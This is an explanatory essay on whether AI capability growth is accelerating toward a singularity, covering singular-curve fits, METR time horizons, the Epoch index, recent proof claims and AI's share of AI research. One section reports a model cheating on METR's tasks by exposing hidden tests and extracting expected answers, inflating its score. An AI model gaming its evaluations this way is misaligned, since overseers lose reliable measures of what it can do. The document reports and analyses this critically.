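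Some changes of scale can make a finite improvement appear infinite. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. A system that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in a hundred tasks. At 99.9 per cent, it makes one in a thousand, and at 100 per cent the gap between failures is infinite, although accuracy has risen by only one percentage point in total. Ord compares this with the mathematics of black holes. The first description of one, in 1916, contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

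The same problem affects the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI capability from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Ord notes that it behaves much like a mean time between failures. A simplified AI system with a 10 per cent chance of ruining its task in each hour of work completes half of all tasks that last 6.6 hours. If its makers cut that chance by two percentage points a year, the horizon rises to 8.3 hours, then 11, 17 and 34, and becomes infinite in the fifth year. The percentage growth rate rises every year and the curve ends in a singularity, although the makers reduce the hourly chance of failure by the same small amount each year.

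Real systems do not fail at such a steady rate, but the example shows that an AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in METR's collection, however long they lasted. Ord argues that it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn continually, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. He also doubts that longer horizons alone would greatly shorten the feedback loop, because a horizon measures how long a task an AI can finish, not how fast it works.

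### The population curve that pointed to November 2026

The best-known attempt to fit a singular curve to real data concerned people, not machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula's typical error was about 7 per cent over two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, worked with his two co-authors at the University of Illinois. Their formula solves the growth equation with r at about 2.01, so it gives nearly the same curve as the worked example. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains.

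Von Foerster and colleagues also had a reason to expect such a curve. In most models of animal populations, crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so von Foerster and colleagues argued that they act less like rivals for food than like a single player in a game against nature, and that a larger population plays better. The economist Michael Kremer later built a similar link between population and technology into a model of long-run growth.

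The curve reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. The stated margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* notes that it is also von Foerster's 115th birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not believe people would multiply to infinity. He wanted to draw attention to population growth, and his paper called for a mechanism to keep the world's population steady.

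The day has now passed. According to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), the United Nations projected 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026, with growth of 0.83 per cent over the year. The formula gives more than 470 billion for that same July date. The UN figures come from the 2024 edition of its projections. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reported that this edition puts the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

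The formula held up for decades before it failed. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* quotes the historian Alan MacEachern as saying that it beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in the same article that the growth rate had already peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared. Both can be right because population at first grew faster than the formula required and built up a lead. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date.

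Anyone who compared only population size with the curve would therefore have thought the forecast sound for about thirty years after the acceleration ended. The growth rate diverged from the forecast much earlier. By 2000 the formula required growth of 3.7 per cent a year, while DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, using UN data, puts the actual rate at the start of that decade at roughly 1.2 per cent.

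The forecast failed because technology kept improving but no longer raised the rate of population growth. This broke the feedback loop that Alexander (2019) describes in *1960*, in which more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people. Medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had sped up growth by keeping more children alive, not by making families want more of them. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that once fewer children died, families had fewer children, especially as contraception and city life spread.

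The world's population could not have followed the curve to the end in any case, because a month before the final date the formula requires it to double in about two weeks, and a pregnancy takes nine months. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, says the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic change as a timeless law.

The margin of five and a half years was also misleading, because it assumed that the formula had the right form and would continue to hold. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, reports that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is raised from 0.99 to 1.17. That is a judgement by eye, not a statistical test, but it suggests that two thousand years of data were also consistent with a very different date.

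### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made the most direct objection to any claim that we are living at the start of a singularity. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, he pointed out that an exponential curve has no knee, yet anyone who plots one up to the present sees a long flat stretch and then a near-vertical rise at the right-hand edge. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a graph in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have put the singularity in 1800. The investor Steve Jurvetson, quoted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), observed that if one waits five years and plots the curve again, the apparent bend has moved forward by five years.

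Kelly also attacked a chart of Kurzweil's that shows major events in the history of life and technology coming ever closer together. The chart plots years before the present on a logarithmic axis. The blogger Kevin Drum extended its line to his own day, which made the singularity seem to be happening already. Kurzweil replied that such a line cannot be extended and that the chart only shows that change has sped up. He wrote that a straight line can be extended if time is on a linear axis and only the measured quantity is on a logarithmic one, provided that the technology behind the trend does not reach its limits.

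Kurzweil agreed with Kelly about the mathematics but disagreed about what matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, along a curve of the same shape, and the effects were far larger. This is a good reply, but it defines the singularity by the consequences of growth rather than by the curve, so one then has to say which level of capability changes the world, and why.

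Kelly's objection holds for a pure exponential, but it does not show that every change of pace is an illusion. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the date of any departure from that line does not depend on who draws the graph. The growth rate of world population peaked in the early 1960s, and anyone plotting the data in 2026 or 2100 will find the peak at the same date.

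AI progress could contain such a turning point. Ord describes a plausible course in which growth starts at one exponential rate, set by human researchers. It then speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into a second, faster exponential, and eventually levels off. On a logarithmic graph, the two exponentials would appear as straight stretches with a bend between them. A sharp bend would remain after any smooth change of scale, but slight curvature might disappear. Detecting the bend would require using the same measure before and after it, with errors that are small compared with the change in slope.

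A singular curve also avoids the objection because observers at different times should agree on its date. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures available to him, could have predicted their doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their estimates would have converged on one date instead of receding as time passed. Population later departed from the curve, so this agreement shows only that the past data fitted it well.

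In 2026 Kelly agreed with a reader of his newsletter that a phase transition, such as the freezing of water, is a change in how the parts are organised and need not involve a special rate. He said that he too had confused the two ideas, and added that such a transition could come "any day now". His argument about exponential curves still stands, but it no longer counts against people who define the singularity as a reorganisation.

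### A date from five data series

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026), a half-joking exercise, shows how easily a weak fit can produce an exact date. Pedersen fitted singular curves to five series: scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge; the amount of AI output a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot assistant; and the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI. When he fitted all five together, the best date was always the latest his search allowed. A singular curve with a very distant date is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well enough.

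Pedersen then looked for series that favoured a definite date on their own. Only the count of papers did, and it gave a Tuesday in 2034. He reported that his date depended entirely on that series. He concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them was accelerating. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, he corrected them, but the date did not change because those scores had never affected it.

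The other four series do not show that machines improve at a constant rate. An MMLU score cannot run to infinity because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Copilot's share of code has the same limit, and he had only two data points for it, which a curve with two adjustable constants can always fit. He fitted the logarithm of output per dollar, and a straight line on that scale means exponential growth.

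Even the count of papers may not follow a singular curve. Pedersen's test compares a singular curve with a straight line, but exponential growth also bends away from a straight line. Suppose a quantity grows as e^(0.1t) and is observed in years 0, 5 and 10. His type of curve, fitted through those three points, predicts that the quantity will become infinite in year 25, about fifteen years after the last observation, although it never will. If the observations are instead from years 10, 15 and 20, the predicted date moves to year 35.

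## What measurements of AI capability show

Several of Pedersen's series could not be used to date a singularity because they had a ceiling or too few points. Most AI tests also have a ceiling. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models usually soon get nearly full marks on a test, somebody writes a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two. Detecting a change of pace requires a scale that covers both weak and strong models. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are the two best-known attempts at one.

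### How METR builds a time horizon

METR grades each task by how long it takes a person. It pays software, machine learning and computer security professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

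An AI agent then attempts every task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One can write the curve as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. If b is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of h, so a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours has an 80 per cent horizon of one hour.

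METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, corrects some common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are probably too long, because the contractors were new to each task and someone who already knew the project would need less time.

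### The series and its doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50 per cent horizon of 3.5 minutes on that set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, GPT-5 reached 214 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

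In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50 per cent time horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent at a task length beyond the data, and a few successes or failures can change the estimate greatly.

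METR published its next set of tasks, which included much longer ones, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
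|---|---|---|
| January 2026, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026, as reported by Faisal | 3.6 months | 10 times |

In the January estimates, later starting dates give shorter doubling times. Either a growth rate that keeps rising or a single increase around the start of 2024 could produce this pattern, since in the second case the longer periods would mix slow years with fast ones. The November figure is longer than 89 days (about 2.9 months), so it doesn't support a growth rate that keeps rising. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the faster growth to heavy new spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when that spending could no longer grow so much faster than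 other spending. The November report shows little sign of this slowdown so far.

METR also compared how well different curves fitted the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the kind of singular curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population. This is direct evidence against singular growth in the horizon, although the data cover only the first year or so of the faster period.

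Changing the tasks also changes the results. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes, but its estimate on the larger task set of January 2026 was 214 minutes, an increase of more than half. METR (2026) said that most of the new estimates fell within the old uncertainty ranges. But if a revision raises the estimates for recent models and lowers those for older ones, the trend becomes steeper even though the models haven't changed.

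### How cheating moved one model's score

Because software scores METR's tasks, a model can raise its result by exploiting the scorer. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer.

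| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between 11 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. That range is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

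METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of rival models. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the assessment relies on the trend, Sol's horizon cannot be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

### One change of rate, and perhaps a second

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes a different approach. It combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number for each model. The method assumes that each model has an ability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is then:

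score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits these values to all the available results together. Two models that were never run on the same test can still be compared through other models that were run on both tests. The size of a point on the index is a convention, so the index is better for comparing one year's gain with another's than for judging how large a gain is.

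GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this index, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

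On these figures, the growth rate appears to have risen once, in 2024, and stayed fairly steady since. If it had kept rising, Epoch's later estimate should have been higher than its earlier one. A second rise of 90 per cent would have brought the rate to about 28 points a year, but from GPT-5 to Astra it was about 16.

Epoch's fitted trends use more models and are more reliable than comparisons between individual models. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, which implies a rate of only 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, and these three models alone might suggest that progress was still speeding up. However, an error of two points in o1's score would change that rate by three points a year.

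Data from inside Anthropic point to a second change. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and published their findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of this to AI's help with the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

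METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A single company can also double its rate of progress by catching up with its rivals, without the industry's best score rising any faster than before. Outsiders cannot easily verify the result either, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

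A second change would not prove that the rate keeps rising, but it would make the single-change account much harder to defend. The public models of 2027 should help settle this. If the rest of the industry has sped up as Anthropic seems to have, the best ECI score should rise by nearly 30 points a year instead of about 15.

### When a test fills up

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent for the models available when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent at the start of September.

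The score rose by about 7 points a month until July and by about 24 points a month after that. If we treat the score as a chance of success, which is only roughly right, the odds of success rose at a nearly steady rate, about threefold a month in the earlier period and slightly less in the later one. A steady improvement in ability can produce a sudden surge in the score because many puzzles of similar difficulty become solvable at about the same time. After that, the curve has to flatten even if the models keep improving.

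Astra's score also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with another that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers could not use the second harness. A graph that ran from Opus 5's 30.2 per cent to 99.9 per cent would show a jump of about 70 points, more than half of it due to the harness. The higher score helps in judging what Astra can do with the best support, but only the lower one belongs on the same curve as Opus 5's.

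The best score on the original 50 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's research-level mathematics test, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Models clearly improved a great deal, but the two scores do not give an exact rate because they come from different sets of problems. Errors in an answer key can also make scores level off while models are still improving, because some correct solutions get no credit. Now that AI has solved every problem, the test can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

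The clearest case of growth above the earlier trend comes from computer security. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that the newest models did better on the institute's cyber tasks than the trend since 2024 predicted. This is stronger evidence of acceleration than a high score on a single test, because it compares new models with a forecast. But a few results above the trend could reflect either a one-time jump or a faster rate of improvement, and only later models can show which. Success is also unusually easy to check in computer security, since an attacker either gets into a system or does not.

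### The mathematical claims of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, AI companies claimed solutions to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The most important was the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even integers, every point where the zeta function equals zero is a complex number with a real part of exactly one half. If this is true, it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out.

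On 6 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician who had never expected to see even the weaker version proved in his lifetime. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published what he believed to be a proof of the full hypothesis, developed with an internal version of Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

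Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians know fast methods for calculating the determinant of a large grid, but Valiant conjectured that none exist for the permanent. In technical terms, he conjectured that the class of problems called VP is strictly smaller than the class called VNP.

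| Claim | Checks reported by early December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and proof of the classical version | Human understanding of the proof; the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize |
| VP is not VNP (Anthropic) | Three independently written proof checkers accepted it | Full review by mathematicians |
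| VP is not VNP (OpenAI) | OpenAI published a Lean version | Full review by mathematicians |
| Best exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25 (OpenAI) | Mathematicians wrote up and extended October's proof that 2.25 is achievable; OpenAI published a Lean version of the rest | Review of November's proof that nothing lower is possible |

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the Riemann proof on 21 November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools also confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. This matters because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement written in code, which might differ from what mathematicians meant. The certificate does not cover the more general version that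 Alpöge also claims. The Clay institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its rules normally require publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Valiant proofs have had less scrutiny. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's statement that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports the outside machine checks of Anthropic's version, along with OpenAI's nine further papers of 24 November. One of these papers claims a way to compute the Fourier transform, a standard operation in signal processing, in fewer steps than the fast method used for sixty years. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* quotes Tom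 Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, calling the progress "unprecedented", and also notes that experts need time to study the proofs.

If these results hold up, they are very strong evidence of what AI can now do in mathematics, but much weaker evidence of how fast that ability is growing. Bauschard emphasizes the three months between Anthropic's partial result on the zeta function in August and Alpöge's full proof. But Anthropic said in August that it did not expect its methods to lead to a proof, so the full proof cannot simply be treated as a continuation of the partial result. To measure a rate, somebody would have to fix a list of open problems in advance and count how many AI solved and failed to solve each quarter, since companies have no reason to announce failures.

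The Riemann hypothesis comes closer to such a test than most results, since people had long said that solving it would be a sign of dangerously capable AI. The work still required a mathematician, Alpöge, who steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude moved into some mathematics he had not mastered. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof after nearly 12 years of work without AI. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his former adviser found the draft credible. If it holds up, people may also have been close to a solution without AI.

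### From steep curves to "already under way"

These measurements support the claim that AI capability is rising quickly, and faster than before 2024. That may be enough for people who define the singularity as an accelerating trend, but not for people who define it as a self-accelerating loop or a general superhuman intelligence, because the curves mostly cover tasks that AI is good at and that software can score.

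Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about mass automation. The tasks involve no other agents, rarely require a model to economise on scarce resources, and seldom penalise mistakes. Witkin also thinks the sample of people whose times set the scale is too small and unrepresentative. This last problem would affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. If METR's contractors took twice as long as typical experts on every task, the true horizons would be half as long as reported, but the doubling time would be the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if that ratio changed with the length of the task.

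The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends across fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff found useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had already moved beyond its usual suite in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one on conceptual arguments.

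OpenAI's records of its own research work show a similar gap. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

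These agents are nonetheless improving quickly. In March they completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by autumn they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they can complete at a given success rate more than doubled in about seven months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a stricter standard, 80 per cent success, and finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. If the work got harder, the success rate would understate the progress.

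Low reliability is a reason to expect delay rather than to dismiss the trend. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and b is 1. Its 80 per cent horizon is 10 hours, and its 99 per cent horizon is 24 minutes. If every horizon doubles every four months, the 99 per cent horizon will reach 40 hours a little over two years later. METR expects similar growth at high reliability but cannot measure it well, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

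A measure based on cost gives a more modest picture of AI's research ability. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. People spend roughly $2,500 on each further 1 per cent of speed-up. With budgets of up to $10,000 a run, the best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, managed about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Above a budget of about $3,300, people were better value in every case. Because the test has no pass mark, it can still show progress when models already pass every task in a pass-or-fail test. However, it covers only one project and only models older than Astra.

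A feedback loop only requires AI to be good at AI research, not at everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. AI research involves a lot of code and many experiments with measurable results, and the capability curves rise fastest on these kinds of work. It also requires people to choose which experiments are worth running, and models were still well behind on that kind of judgement in the November tests.

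## How much of AI research AI now does

AI research runs in a cycle. Researchers choose a question, write code, run experiments, judge the results, and use what worked to train the next model. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most about AI's part in this cycle. At both companies, agents now do much of the coding and routine experimental work, while people choose most of the questions and decide which results to trust.

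### One turn of the cycle

People still do most of the work of choosing research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own researchers, found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's coding agents wrote. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's specialists said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mainly from people. Those who work on post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, credited people with all the main ideas. In pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, some had worked out solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

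Research also involves many smaller choices about what to try next, and Anthropic tested Claude on these. It deliberately picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher was about to make a poor choice and take a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the choice made by Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51 per cent of the time, and the choice made by Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about a fifth of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it is already better than a researcher's.

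AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other step. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest. It doesn't measure the work of engineers who decide what to build and which attempts to accept, but who may not write any of the resulting code. People also have to review the code, which Anthropic says has become a bottleneck. Claude now checks every proposed change as well, and Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

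Agents' success at running experiments depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, estimated how often agents completed work without help. The table combines its figures with others from the same research in the Russian report and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap.

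| Work at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These rates do not measure how serious a failure is. An agent that misses a fault in a large training run could waste days of computing, while a poor answer to a technical question might waste ten minutes of a colleague's time.

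Agents do best when an experiment has a clear score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up. The starting code mattered a lot in METR's test on a small language model, where the best AI models gained very little on code that volunteers had already made much faster.

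Anthropic also gave agents a whole research problem: how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

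Judging results is harder to hand over to AI because an agent's work can look finished when it is wrong. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at assessing code, data and scientific writing, and TechRadar reports that apparently complete work can need substantial correction. People also make the final decisions on whether to scale up a training run, pause it or release the resulting model, although agents may monitor the run and write much of its code.

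### What "leads" and "research intern" mean

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At the fifth, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at one of these two levels, and no area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

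According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built this index from Slack messages and other internal work records and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. Written records may also leave out some of what people contribute. For example, two researchers might settle a project's direction over lunch and never write down how they decided.

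The rise from 1 to 26 per cent counts only tasks that crossed the line between "collaborates" and "leads", so it does not show a 26-fold increase in ability. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. The figure would then rise quickly for a while and slow down once only the hard tasks were left.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate or limit on human help. In the same report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. By October, agents completed 35 per cent of tasks of that length by themselves.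 OpenAI may well have systems that sometimes finish several days' work, but an employer would expect a human intern to do so more reliably.

The two companies' success rates cannot be compared directly. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its engineers' most open-ended coding tasks in May, while OpenAI's figure for October was 35 per cent. Anthropic used Claude to judge success and grouped tasks by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI grouped them by how long a person would need.

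OpenAI also measures how long its agents work, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work, and by October each researcher used 5.7 a day. The median researcher's use of agents cost $600 a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that a typical research employee's "output", presumably meaning the text that agents generate, had risen 124-fold since December. These figures show how much researchers use agents, but an agent-workday spent on a dead end counts as much as one that solves the problem.

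### More code, more output and faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The factor by which AI raises a person's output or speed is called uplift. A researcher's output depends on more than code, and progress in AI depends on more than researchers' output, so the three can grow at very different rates.

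In a simple economic model, one could write a researcher's output as:

output = C^a × H^(1−a)

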